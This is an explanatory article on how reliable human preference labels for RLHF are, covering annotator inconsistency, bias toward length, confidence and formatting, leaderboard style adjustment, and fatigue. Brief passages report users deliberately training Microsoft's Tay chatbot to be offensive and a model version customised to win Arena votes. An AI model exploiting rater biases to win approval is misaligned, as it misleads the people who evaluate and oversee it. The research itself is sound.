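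Studies of job applicants give a rough idea of how much observation matters. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 people, who presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they thought an AI would assess them. The parallel is loose because these people wanted the machine to select them and were not teaching it anything. One of the studies included the kind of comparison that the webcam experiment lacked. Participants described how they approach tasks for an AI assessor, for a human assessor, or with no mention of assessment. Among the 1,138 who completed both stages of the study, the average first-stage score for analytical thinking was 5.42 out of 7 with no assessor, 5.60 for the human (0.18 higher) and 5.85 for the AI (0.43 higher).

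Differences of this size can change who gets a job. The researchers calculated that if an employer required a score above 6, 27% of the participants would pass under AI assessment but fail under human assessment. The effect also appeared outside imagined applications, when people ranked their own qualities to win a place in a real research pool.

Goergen and colleagues traced most of this to people's assumptions about which traits an algorithm rates highly. When they asked people to consider how those assumptions might be wrong, the difference between AI and human assessment disappeared. People who were asked to write down why an algorithm might take emotion and intuition into account presented themselves as less analytical than people facing a human assessor.

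Treiman and colleagues did not tell participants in their 2023 ultimatum game study how the AI would use their answers, so these participants also had to guess. Some might have imagined an AI that copies people's sense of fairness, and others one that looks for the lowest offer people will accept. The researchers expect that people would punish low offers more if they knew the AI was trying to maximise its own earnings. If they are right, the choices in a training set depend partly on what participants are told about the AI's goal.

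Small stakes are another reason for caution. People accept more unfair offers when more money is involved, so the effect might shrink if a rejection cost $50. This matters less for paid annotation, because annotators usually earn the same whichever answer they prefer, so expressing a view about how an AI should behave costs them nothing. Relying on a single game is the more serious limit. Most people agree that $1 out of $10 is a mean offer, so when they are told that an AI is learning from them, their responses shift in the same direction. Where people disagree about what is right, the shifts could cancel out or the largest group could prevail, and these experiments provide no way to predict which.

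### Feeds and a chatbot

Treiman got the idea for the research from her own social media feed. She told the newspaper that she deliberately swipes past some videos, or avoids clicking on them, so that the algorithm will show her fewer like them. A person who does this may skip a video she would have enjoyed once, and the system will record a lack of interest. This is only one user's account, but skipping a video is easy, and it means giving up less than rejecting money does.

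Machine learning researchers call such behaviour strategic manipulation. The models that Treiman and colleagues review assume that people respond to an algorithm in whatever way benefits them most. The 2025 experiments are evidence against that assumption, because people who could have gained by training a compliant AI did not do so.

Users can also train a system out of malice. In 2016 Microsoft launched Tay, a Twitter chatbot that was supposed to learn from conversations. Users deliberately trained it to be racist, sexist and anti-Semitic, it began to post offensive messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. There was no control group, so nobody knows how the same people would have talked to a chatbot that could not learn. But the episode is a reason not to treat the ultimatum experiments as proof that people will generally use their influence over a machine to improve it.

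### Is the shift a bias?

Treiman and colleagues describe the change as a problem for algorithms meant to learn unbiased representations of human preferences. The change is an error if the developer wants to predict which offers people will accept. But if the developer wants to decide how an AI ought to divide money, the choices people make when they know they are teaching it may be better evidence than their ordinary ones. Like the people who trained the virtual dogs, they may be telling the learner what to do, which is the annotator's job in RLHF.

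Treiman illustrates the danger with a self-driving car. People who knew they were training it might drive with special care, and in a city like St. Louis, where drivers often run short yellow lights, a perfectly careful car might be more dangerous. The car needs records of ordinary driving to predict what the drivers around it will do. Careful driving could still be useful evidence for how the car itself should behave, as long as the car also allows for the drivers behind it. A developer who collects one set of data for both purposes will get at least one of them wrong.

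Even if people reject an offer to show how an AI should behave, their message is unclear. Rejecting $2 could mean that an AI should offer more, that it should refuse such offers itself, or that greedy players deserve punishment. Researchers can ask about the norm directly. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) has participants rate each possible choice in an economic game as socially appropriate or inappropriate, with either a person or a language model making the decision. Researchers then don't have to infer the norm from what people accept, but participants lose no money by calling a choice inappropriate, as they would by rejecting an offer of even a few cents.

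People who care about fairness don't always mean the same thing by it. Treiman and colleagues give the example of allocating kidneys for transplant, where people disagree about how much weight to give a patient's waiting time, age and urgency. If the people training such a system each made their choices a little fairer by their own standards, the result would depend on who took part.

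## Do annotators hold the preferences they report?

Annotators often have to give opinions on things they have never thought about, such as how a chatbot should talk about a celebrity. Survey researchers and psychologists have studied answers like these since the 1960s. Their work suggests that an annotator may have no preference, may form one while answering, or may understand the question differently from the developer who wrote it.

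### Answers without opinions

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse analysed interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions several times, about two years apart. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had tossed a coin. Their party loyalties were much more stable, so they were not answering everything carelessly.

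Converse explained the pattern with a model in which some people have a fixed opinion and everyone else answers at random. If s is the share with a fixed opinion, the share who take the same side twice is

s + (1 − s) / 2

because half of the random answers match by chance. Thirteen in 20 is 0.65, which makes s 0.3, so only three people in ten would have a real opinion. The model also predicts that answers four years apart should match as well as answers two years apart, since random answers don't drift. Converse found this on most questions. The model fitted almost perfectly on one of them, about whether government or private business should provide housing and electric power. It fitted the others less well, and he thought this was because a few people had really changed their minds.

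Researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude. Critics of Converse argued that a poor question can produce unstable answers even from people with firm views. Converse could partly answer them, because people who had raised a subject unprompted gave much more stable answers to the same questions about it. The dispute matters for annotation because a developer should discard random answers but rewrite a poor question.

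### Preferences made on the spot

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic used gambles to show that people may favour one option when they choose between two and the other when they put a number on each. Suppose one gamble offers a 90% chance of $4 and another a 20% chance of $18 (invented figures), so that both are worth $3.60 on average. People tend to choose the likely win but put a higher price on the gamble with the bigger prize. This pattern is known as a preference reversal.

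Slovic argued in 1995 that people often have no complete ranking of the options and instead construct a preference while answering, based on what the question makes salient. Asking people to price a bet draws their attention to the money, while asking them to choose between bets gives the odds more weight. Wording can also change people's decisions about the same operation, depending on whether it is described as having "90% survival" or "10% mortality".

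*Peering Through Preferences* (2023) applies the same idea to feedback on language models. It converts the ratings of two answers into a ranking and checks whether that ranking matches a direct comparison of them. If answer A gets 4 out of 5 and answer B gets 3, but B wins the comparison, the two forms of feedback would train a reward model in opposite directions.

This measure also counts milder mismatches. If both answers get a 4 and A wins the comparison, the ratings may have been too coarse to record a slight preference. The formula also doesn't include the annotator's identity, so unless the same person gave both judgements, a mismatch may only mean that two people disagreed.

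### When "helpful" means different things

Even a firm preference can mislead a developer if annotators understand the question differently. A question has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in different groups of people. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and easy to act on to a third.

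Suppose a student tells a chatbot she failed an exam. Answer A gives her a revision plan and answer B consoles her. Half the annotators take "helpful" to mean informative and score A at 80 and B at 40. The other half take it to mean supportive and reverse the scores. Both answers average 60, so a reward model learns that they are equally helpful, although everyone may agree that A is more informative and B more comforting.

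Asking the annotators again would not reveal the problem, because each would give the same scores as before. Psychologists look for such problems by comparing people from different groups who answer most of a questionnaire alike, and checking whether they still answer one item differently. Tailoring a model to each annotator would not help, since the annotators may disagree about what a word means rather than about what the student needs. The developer could instead ask them to rate information and comfort separately.

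### Looking for contradictions in annotation data

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable preferences in two existing datasets. The first comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), for which 1,500 people around the world talked to language models and rated the answers with a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but did not show it to them. The second comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), for which 100 people rated 150 prompts from 0 to 100 for how harmful it would be for an AI to answer them.

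The researchers used a language model to convert each prompt into a list of numbers, and treated prompts with similar lists as similar in meaning. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. If one annotator's scores for a similar pair differed by 15 points or more, they counted the pair as inconsistent. They chose 15 points because it was about one standard deviation of such differences.

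| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs rated by the same person | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Inconsistent share for the median annotator | 56.4% | 36.7% |

Many of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs are not contradictions. The prompts were identical in 135 pairs, but the answers were also identical in only 65 of those. In the other 70, people gave different scores to different answers, as the task asked them to.

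The median of 56.4% seems to come from a much larger set of pairs. In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues use the same similarity threshold and count 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (55%) as inconsistent. This set may include many more pairs of different answers, since PRISM participants rated up to four models' answers to each opening message.

The PluriHarms figure has a similar weakness. Its 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts. Li and colleagues had used a language model to write variants of each starting prompt that differed in harm. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of the pairs equivalent, but in each of the other four they thought one prompt was more harmful. For example, one prompt asks how a school records and shares grades, and the other asks what personal details the school keeps about its pupils.

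By the definitions in the paper's appendix, about 106 of the 240 inconsistencies are cases where annotators scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, even though the researchers considered this the right response.

The three equivalent pairs provide better evidence. Annotators' scores on these pairs differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. The average scores for the two versions were 79.6 and 64.7, so the wording affected the group as well.

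Even here, the annotators may have understood the requests differently. The version with the higher average mentions ignoring alarms, while the other mentions maximising power output, which someone who knows little about reactors might read as a question about efficiency. One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent. A follow-up survey tested two reworded pairs on only 15 people and found a statistically reliable difference for one pair.

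### Forty-four repeated answers

For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the PRISM cases in which an annotator had given different scores to the same answer, from the same model, to the same prompt. They sorted the remaining 44 cases, which had score gaps of 15 to 90 points, into four categories.

| Category | Cases | Average gap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 36.5 | A standard reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 |
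| Constructed preference | 14 | 33.1 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact (confusion or careless reading) | 4 | 31.0 | An answer that only repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 22.0 | An AI's agreement that someone who leads an insurrection is not a good person, rated 63 and 85 |

The table doesn't show that 57% of annotations are non-attitudes, because the researchers selected the 44 cases for their differing scores and left out every identical answer that received similar scores. The table may also count some people more than once, since the three scores for "Hello" make three pairs that all differ by more than 15 points.

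The researchers sorted the cases by judgement, considering the type of content, the quality of the answer, the pattern of scores, whether the criteria conflicted, and whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference. If they could not imagine such a preference, they usually called the case a non-attitude.

Ghafouri and colleagues put all 18 inconsistencies on generic content, such as greetings and thanks, in that category. This result largely follows from how they sorted the cases, though they present it as support for their scheme. The annotator who rated the greeting may have had a clear idea of what a good greeting is and used the slider carelessly. The researchers acknowledge that they can't observe what annotators were thinking and that others might classify borderline cases differently.

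The interface may explain some of the gaps. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that a rating scale adds noise to each person's scores because it demands more thought than a ranking. After the opening message of a conversation, participants rated two answers from the same model together. Some identical answers may therefore have appeared side by side, and different scores for those would not show that a preference changed over time. Four of the nine PRISM examples that Ghafouri and colleagues describe also include a score of exactly 50. Some people may have meant to give a middle score, but if the slider started at the midpoint, others may never have moved it.

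### Are consistent annotators better annotators?

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistency affects the overall verdict on a prompt. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated for each annotator and theme

inconsistency = variance of the ratings within the theme / variance expected in random sets of the same person's ratings.

A value near 1 means the annotator's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Most annotators averaged below 1, so their ratings were somewhat consistent within themes. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Across annotators, inconsistency and average harm rating correlated at −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes the overall judgement more permissive as well as noisier.

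The upper limit of the scale could produce some of this pattern. An annotator who rates everything between 90 and 100 can never produce a 15-point gap, so she would count as perfectly consistent on the earlier test. The ratio accounts for this because all her ratings vary little, but it would miss the problem in an annotator whose scores cluster near the top only for serious themes.

Suppose a lenient annotator rates five prompts in a theme 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100, a variance of 200. A strict annotator sees the same differences between the prompts but adds 25 points to every score, up to the limit of 100. Her scores are 85, 95, 100, 100 and 100, and the variance falls to 34. If the lenient annotator's ratings as a whole run evenly from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, the two annotators' overall variances are 1,000 and about 700. The ratio of theme variance to overall variance is therefore 0.20 for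 the lenient annotator and 0.05 for the strict one.

The actual ratings suggest a similar effect at the bottom of the scale. Two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives both averaged 6.2, and 89% of annotators gave them scores within 15 points of each other. For two equivalent questions about security research, which averaged 48 and 49, the figure was 63%.

The ratio also penalises annotators for noticing real differences between prompts. Li and colleagues chose prompts across the whole range from harmless to harmful, and the harm levels they intended correlated at 0.59 with people's ratings. An annotator who distinguishes between prompts about children will have a higher ratio than one who rates them all 95. Removing the less consistent half of annotators may therefore keep strict or undiscriminating people along with those who have stable views.

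Ghafouri and colleagues tested the effect of removing less consistent annotators by simulating panels of five, which called a prompt harmful if most members rated it above 50. They report that the removal changed the verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but the figure in their appendix is 17 of 150 prompts, or 11.3%. Another 11 verdicts changed when they kept only the less consistent annotators. The two counts add up to 18.7% of prompts, but they come from different comparisons.

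Verdicts also change more easily in this dataset than in many others, because Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline prompts. A good control would be to remove a random half of the annotators and count how many verdicts change.

### Inattention and noise

Ghafouri and colleagues argue against inattention, the simplest explanation for all these inconsistencies, because the inconsistencies remain among annotators who pass attention checks and vary with the content and wording. They also found that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted who was inconsistent. In their model of the ratio, the theme accounted for about half the variance and the annotator for about a tenth. This makes it unlikely that a few bad annotators cause most of the problem, although themes may also differ in how varied their prompts are.

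The attention checks can't rule out brief lapses. Li and colleagues used three checks and excluded the eight people who failed any of them. An annotator who loses concentration on one prompt in ten has a 73% chance of passing all three, and will rate about 15 of the 150 prompts without proper attention. Lapses may also depend on content, since technical prompts are easier to skim than simple ones.

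Another objection is that engineers could handle unstable answers with a better model of noise. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models are useful for weak preferences. If someone chooses answer A over B in 75% of contexts, it can make sense to train on that as a slight preference, which the Bradley–Terry model converts to a score difference of 1.1. But an annotator who always picks the first answer shown would produce the same data if A came first 75% of the time. A developer can use a noise model to tell these annotators apart only if they have recorded the order and varied it independently of the answers, so they still need better data collection.

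Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting annotators by consistency would produce a better reward model. Their results give developers a reason to test their annotators, but not yet to discard the inconsistent ones.

### Cheap checks and what they miss

Developers rarely ask the same person to judge the same output twice, so most preference datasets can't show how stable the answers are. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between the two showings. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 project.

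Asking an annotator 20 comparisons a second time is enough to detect someone who answers at random. They would match their earlier choices about ten times, with a 0.6% chance of matching 16 or more. A single repeat is much less useful, because a random answer matches the earlier one half the time.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports a check of whether annotators repeat their own ratings, although they rated how similar two answers were, not which they preferred. They saw some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the answers in reverse order. Each repeat rating was within one point of the first on a five-point scale. This test is fairly easy, because two random ratings would be that close 52% of the time, but random raters would be unlikely to pass it on every pair.

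The same annotators often disagreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.61 for similarity of form but only 0.33 for similarity of meaning, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They may have held stable but different views, or understood "meaning" differently, and repeating the items can't show which.

Rewording an item tests whether an annotator's judgement depends on how the item is presented. The new version must keep the same meaning. Changing "Is this response accurate?" to "Is this response accurate and complete?", for example, makes it a different question. A developer can give the two versions to different people at almost no extra cost, or give both to the same person on different days. The second method gives clearer evidence, because two groups may differ for other reasons. A large gap between the answers does not show which wording,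 if either, captures what the person thinks.

Repeating a comparison with the two answers swapped helps identify annotators who favour a position on the screen. This check works best alongside repeating the comparison in its original order, as the expected results for four imaginary annotators show.

| How the annotator chooses | Same choice when the order stays the same | Same choice when the order is swapped |
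|---|---|---|
| By a stable view of the content | 100% | 100% |
| Always the first answer | 100% | 0% |
| At random | 50% | 50% |
| Always the longer answer | 100% | 100% |

A "no preference" option lets people avoid inventing an opinion. Survey researchers have found that adding "don't know" to a question can greatly change the distribution of answers. Developers should offer "equally good" as a separate option, because an annotator who can't judge two medical answers is giving different information from one who finds them equally accurate. A "no preference" option won't identify people who choose an answer anyway to seem cooperative or knowledgeable, and some may use it to save effort. Ghafouri and colleagues advise developers to track how often people use it, without penalising them for it.

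None of these checks will reliably expose a misunderstanding that an annotator applies consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 annotators about how they reach their judgements, to find out what they mean by "helpful". Interviews may also miss someone who always picks the longer answer and sincerely believes it is better.

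## Which features of an answer sway annotators apart from its quality?

Checking an answer takes time, but anyone can see at a glance how long it is, how confident it sounds and how neatly it is laid out. An annotator who can't check, or doesn't bother, may judge by these cues instead, and this often works. Suppose, using invented figures, that confident answers are right 80% of the time and hesitant ones 60%, independently of each other. In a pair with one of each, exactly one answer is right 44% of the time, and in nearly three-quarters of those cases it is the confident one. Always picking the confident answer therefore works fairly well, but it no longer helps when a writer, human or machine, sounds confident about everything.

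### Confident mistakes

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how well crowd workers notice errors. In their first experiment, workers from Prolific checked 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models, for ten kinds of error. A separate group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the prompt lowered it much less. The second group may still have cared about facts, because the regression behind this result could only link scores to errors that the first group found, and both groups may have missed many.

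One reason may be lack of time. Workers earned £0.60 for checking a pair of answers, and the median worker made over £13 an hour, which works out at less than three minutes per pair. In that time they had to read the prompt and both answers and look for every kind of error. The instructions also told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google.

For the second experiment, Hosking and colleagues added a hidden instruction to each prompt, telling the model to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", to be cautious and uncertain, to use simple language, or to use complex language. Crowd workers checked 1,500 of the resulting answers for errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of those to estimate the true error rates. These are the results for factual errors, leaving out refusals.

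| Hidden instruction | Crowd workers found an error | Researchers found an error |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers found errors least often in the assertive answers, but the researchers found them most often there. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

The researchers' percentages are consistent with samples of only 48, 59 and 57 answers, with 6, 12 and 14 errors. Chance could explain why their error rate rose with assertiveness. It is much less likely to explain the gap between the crowd workers' 2.2% and the researchers' 24.6% on the assertive answers. But the researchers knew what they were testing and may have applied a stricter standard than the crowd workers did.

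The effort of looking things up can't be the whole explanation either. Annotators can spot repetition without looking anything up, yet crowd workers marked only 1.2% of the assertive answers as repetitive, while the researchers marked 10.5%. The crowd workers may have shown what psychologists call a halo effect, in which a good first impression influences judgements that should be separate.

The attention checks in the first experiment support the same conclusion. In these checks, Hosking and colleagues showed workers an answer that the model had written for a different prompt. Workers rightly marked such answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often. The instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request, and a recipe for sloe gin is just as accurate when someone has asked about something else.

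Another group of workers rated how assertive and how complex each answer was. Overall quality scores correlated at 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. These correlations don't show that tone raised the scores, since better answers may also sound more assertive. Comparing scores under the different hidden instructions is a stronger test, but the instructions changed more than tone. The cautious one raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%.

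### What a reward for length can do

Hosking and colleagues also found that annotators preferred longer answers, until repetition became a problem. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined how much of the improvement from RLHF depends on length. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on three sets of comparisons. Only one set, WebGPT, contains choices by annotators. The comparisons in Stack come from upvotes on technical questions and answers, and a model generated those in RLCD.

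The researchers first trained the model in the usual way, on the scores of a reward model. They then replaced the reward model with a formula that considered only length:

reward = 1 − | length / target length − 1 |

For WebGPT the target was 156 tokens (words or parts of words), so an answer of that length received a reward of 1 and one of 78 tokens received 0.5. The researchers kept the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. In a third method, the starting model wrote eight answers and the researchers kept the longest. Language models simulating annotators then compared the answers from each method with ordinary answers from the starting model.

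| Dataset | Wins with a reward model | Wins with the length formula | Wins for the longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 52% |

The length formula did about as well as the reward model on all three datasets. But the judges may not have simply preferred more words. On WebGPT, the formula lengthened the average answer only from 100 to 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight answers gave an average of 141 tokens and did no better than the starting model. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for moving away from the starting model discouraged repetition, so the model had to lengthen its answers by being more descriptive. Without that penalty, the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD, although it barely changed on Stack. The judges were also language models rather than people, and they may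 have had their own bias towards length.

The labels give more direct evidence about annotators. In the WebGPT data, annotators preferred the longer answer 55.7% of the time, a score difference of only 0.23 in the Bradley–Terry model. Yet the reward model trained on these choices gave scores that correlated at 0.72 with length among answers to the same prompt. Singhal and colleagues then compared answers of similar length from before and after a language model was trained with this reward model. They could attribute only 2% of the gain in reward to anything other than length, though this estimate is rough because the language model wrote few answers as short as its original ones after training. The figure was 15% when training penalized the language model more strongly for departing from its original behavior.

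The researchers then removed comparisons until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. On WebGPT, a reward model trained on the balanced data predicted 52.6% of choices correctly, barely better than chance, compared with 61.5% before balancing. Length may have been the easiest pattern to learn, since the labels otherwise depended on subtler qualities. On Stack, the balanced reward model still predicted 61.9% of choices correctly. The policy trained on it wrote shorter answers than the starting model and beat the policy from standard training 57% of the time.

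### How public rankings adjust for style

Chatbot Arena, a public website that later became LMArena and then Arena, collects comparisons on a much larger scale. A visitor asks a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. The site ranks the models with the Bradley–Terry formula. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the researchers behind the site added style to it:

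P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(strength of A − strength of B + weight × style difference))

The chance that model A wins depends on how much stronger it is than its opponent, plus a bonus or penalty for how its answer looks. The researchers gave separate weights to four style features: length, lists, headings and bold text. They fitted these weights and the models' strengths together, so a model that wins partly by writing at length gets less credit for those wins.

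They measured each style difference in proportion to the total. For length, this is

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

before they put the features on a common scale. An answer of 520 tokens therefore has almost no advantage over one of 500 (0.02), while 40 tokens against 20 counts as a large difference (0.33). Length had by far the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit on the common scale is one standard deviation, as is usual, an advantage of that size in length raises the chance of winning between equally strong models from 50% to 56%.

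Adjusting for length and formatting moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Formatting mattered more for Claude 3 Opus than the small weights for formatting suggest. Adjusting for length alone raised it to 14th, while adjusting for formatting alone raised it to 8th. When many models have similar scores, a small change in score can cause a large change in rank. Arena now publishes each model's best and worst plausible ranks along with its position in the table.

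Regression can't fully separate style from substance. LMSYS gives the example of a model that explains its reasoning, which may make its answers both longer and better. The regression could then attribute some of the improvement to length and penalise the model for a real strength.

Arena later extended the adjustment to emojis and tone. It found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some visitors had asked a chatbot to make fun of them. Claude 3.7 rose in the adjusted ranking, while Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell. Willison (2025) quotes a statement from the site saying that Meta had customised that version "to optimize for human preference".

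The size of these effects depends on the task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site noticed in August 2025 that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, and it went back to the unadjusted formula as the default for search while it studied the difference. In May 2026 it started to count votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons between two models. Visitors in these chats favoured the answer on the left and answers from models made by the same company as the one they had been talking to, so Arena added a term to the formula for each bias. In June 2026 it also launched a ranking of AI agents that uses signs such as file downloads and retries as well as votes.

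There is little sign that visitors have become harder to sway. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025, found that the style weights were "fairly stable" over time. Style could still affect the rankings less than before if models now format their answers more alike. The weights also don't measure how often people miss factual errors, which may be harder to spot in the answers of today's models than in those of the 2023 models that Hosking and colleagues tested. The votes come from the general public, so they don't show whether experts are swayed less.

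### Mistake or taste?

Favouring an answer because it appears on the left is a mistake, since its position on the screen doesn't make it more useful. Length, formatting and tone are harder to judge because they sometimes do. A student may want every step of a proof, and someone reading instructions in a kitchen may need a numbered list. A reasonable test of such a preference is whether the annotator would still hold it after learning what a careful check of the answer would reveal.

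Economists often count whatever people choose as a benefit to them. Caoui, a researcher at the University of Toronto, uses LMArena data to estimate how much users gain from better models. Improvements in intelligence account for 61% of the gain for the average user and 71% for coding. Some of the rest may be a real benefit, such as answers that are easier to read, but some might disappear if users checked the answers.

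Who is choosing also matters. Arena's visitors ask their own questions, so their choices probably reflect what they like, even if they can't tell which answer is right. Annotators usually judge answers they will never use. Hosking and colleagues asked their annotators to imagine they had sent the prompt, but someone imagining they are the user may reward thoroughness that a real user would find tiresome.

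An experiment could separate annotators' mistakes from their tastes by showing them two kinds of answer pairs. In the first, both answers have the same accurate content, but one has headings and bold text. In the second, only the formatted answer contains a factual error. Annotators choose quickly, then choose again after seeing the results of a careful fact-check. The table gives invented figures for the share who would pick the formatted answer.

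| Why annotators like formatting | Same content: quick choice | Same content: after checking | Formatted answer wrong: quick choice | Formatted answer wrong: after checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They take it as a sign of accuracy | 70% | 50% | 70% | 5% |
| It is easier to read, but accuracy comes first | 70% | 70% | 70% | 5% |
| They care only about formatting | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

All three groups make the same quick choices, so ordinary preference data could not distinguish them. On the pairs with an error, the first two groups would still choose alike even after checking the answers. Only the pairs with the same content show that the first group used formatting as a substitute for accuracy, while the second finds formatted answers easier to read. A developer has good reason to correct for the first group's preference and keep the second's.

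Planting errors in advance also means that researchers don't have to estimate how many errors the answers contain. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji compared crowd workers, experts and language models as judges of deliberately flawed answers written by a model.

Length and confidence are harder to test this way than formatting. Making an answer longer means adding either information, which changes the content, or padding, which few people want. Confidence is part of the content, since "the bridge will hold" and "the bridge will probably hold" are different claims. A researcher needs to know how strong the evidence is before deciding which version an annotator should prefer.

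## How do fatigue, pay, instructions and task order change the labels?

The conditions of the work can change a label even when the annotator and the answers stay the same. Most research on annotators looks at stable differences between people, such as beliefs or cultural background. Fatigue, boredom and distress make the same person's labels change over hours or months. A developer can balance stable differences by recruiting a wider mix of people, but this won't help if everyone tires at the same point in a shift.

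### Changes over a session and over a project

Drift is easiest to see in tasks with right answers. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) follows individual annotators in CIFAR-10H, a project in which people sorted small photographs into ten categories with an average accuracy of 94.9%. One annotator was nearly perfect for about 120 photographs and then deteriorated sharply. Another was nearly perfect for most of the session, declined in the second half and partly recovered, despite passing the attention checks. The researchers chose these people because their accuracy changed, so we can't tell from these cases how common drift is.

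Annotators' standards can also shift between sittings. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked passages from research papers as annoying or not. One of them marked 5.6% of the 2026 passages as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, so tiredness during a session probably doesn't explain the increase.

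Agreement between annotators may decay over weeks. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, studied three students, all native speakers of Setswana, who labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After some training they worked through seven batches of about 500. Agreement corrected for chance fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. With five labels, the correction is

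agreement = (share of matching pairs − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5)

so the share of matching pairs fell from 94% to 68%.

The researchers suspected that two of the students had begun repeating labels without much thought. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4 or 1.5 tweets in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. This is weak evidence because, given the dataset's overall mix of labels, tweets in random order would produce runs of about 1.6 by chance, and a batch with few positive tweets would produce longer ones. Speed doesn't explain the decline in agreement either. The students went from about 20 seconds per tweet to under nine, but most of that change came before agreement fell.

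The best predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last student's label for the same tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 0.65 when more than a day passed. Abdulmumin and colleagues link the growing delays to tests and assignment deadlines. But three students who labelled 901 tweets within a minute of one another were probably working side by side, and may have discussed the tweets even though the software hid their labels from one another. The delays also grew as the project went on, so their effect is hard to separate from that of boredom.

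Fatigue could affect all of this, but there are few direct measurements. *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (2024), a laboratory study of a labelling tool, reports signs of fatigue after an hour. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) simulates tired annotators, but its researchers found no figures in their sources for how fatigue affects particular tasks, so they assumed some, such as a 2% drop in performance at each threshold of work.

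### Could stress push everyone the same way?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, ask what would happen if stressful work changed many annotators' preferences in the same direction. They define a rater state shift as a lasting, systematic change in an annotator's feelings, attention or self-control during the work. This shift becomes a rater state confound when the label reflects the annotator's state instead of a stable judgement of the answers. They call it correlated rater state bias when annotators shift together, perhaps because they work for the same vendor or see the same stream of disturbing material.

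Suppose a share f of the labels comes from annotators in a shifted state, which raises their chance of choosing answer A over answer B by δ. The average chance of choosing A is then

p = p₀ + fδ

where p₀ is the chance without the shift. In one of the paper's examples f is 0.2 and δ is 0.15, so an even choice becomes 53 to 47. The Bradley–Terry model turns this into a score difference of 0.12. Training can enlarge it. Under the brake used for InstructGPT, with strength λ, the ideal policy raises the odds of A over B by a factor of e^(0.12/λ), which is 3.3 if λ is 0.1 (an invented value).

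Correlation between annotators doesn't change the average size of this shift, but it makes the data less informative than they look. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide about as much information as 48 independent annotators. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that these values are illustrative and that nobody has measured the correlation for RLHF annotators.

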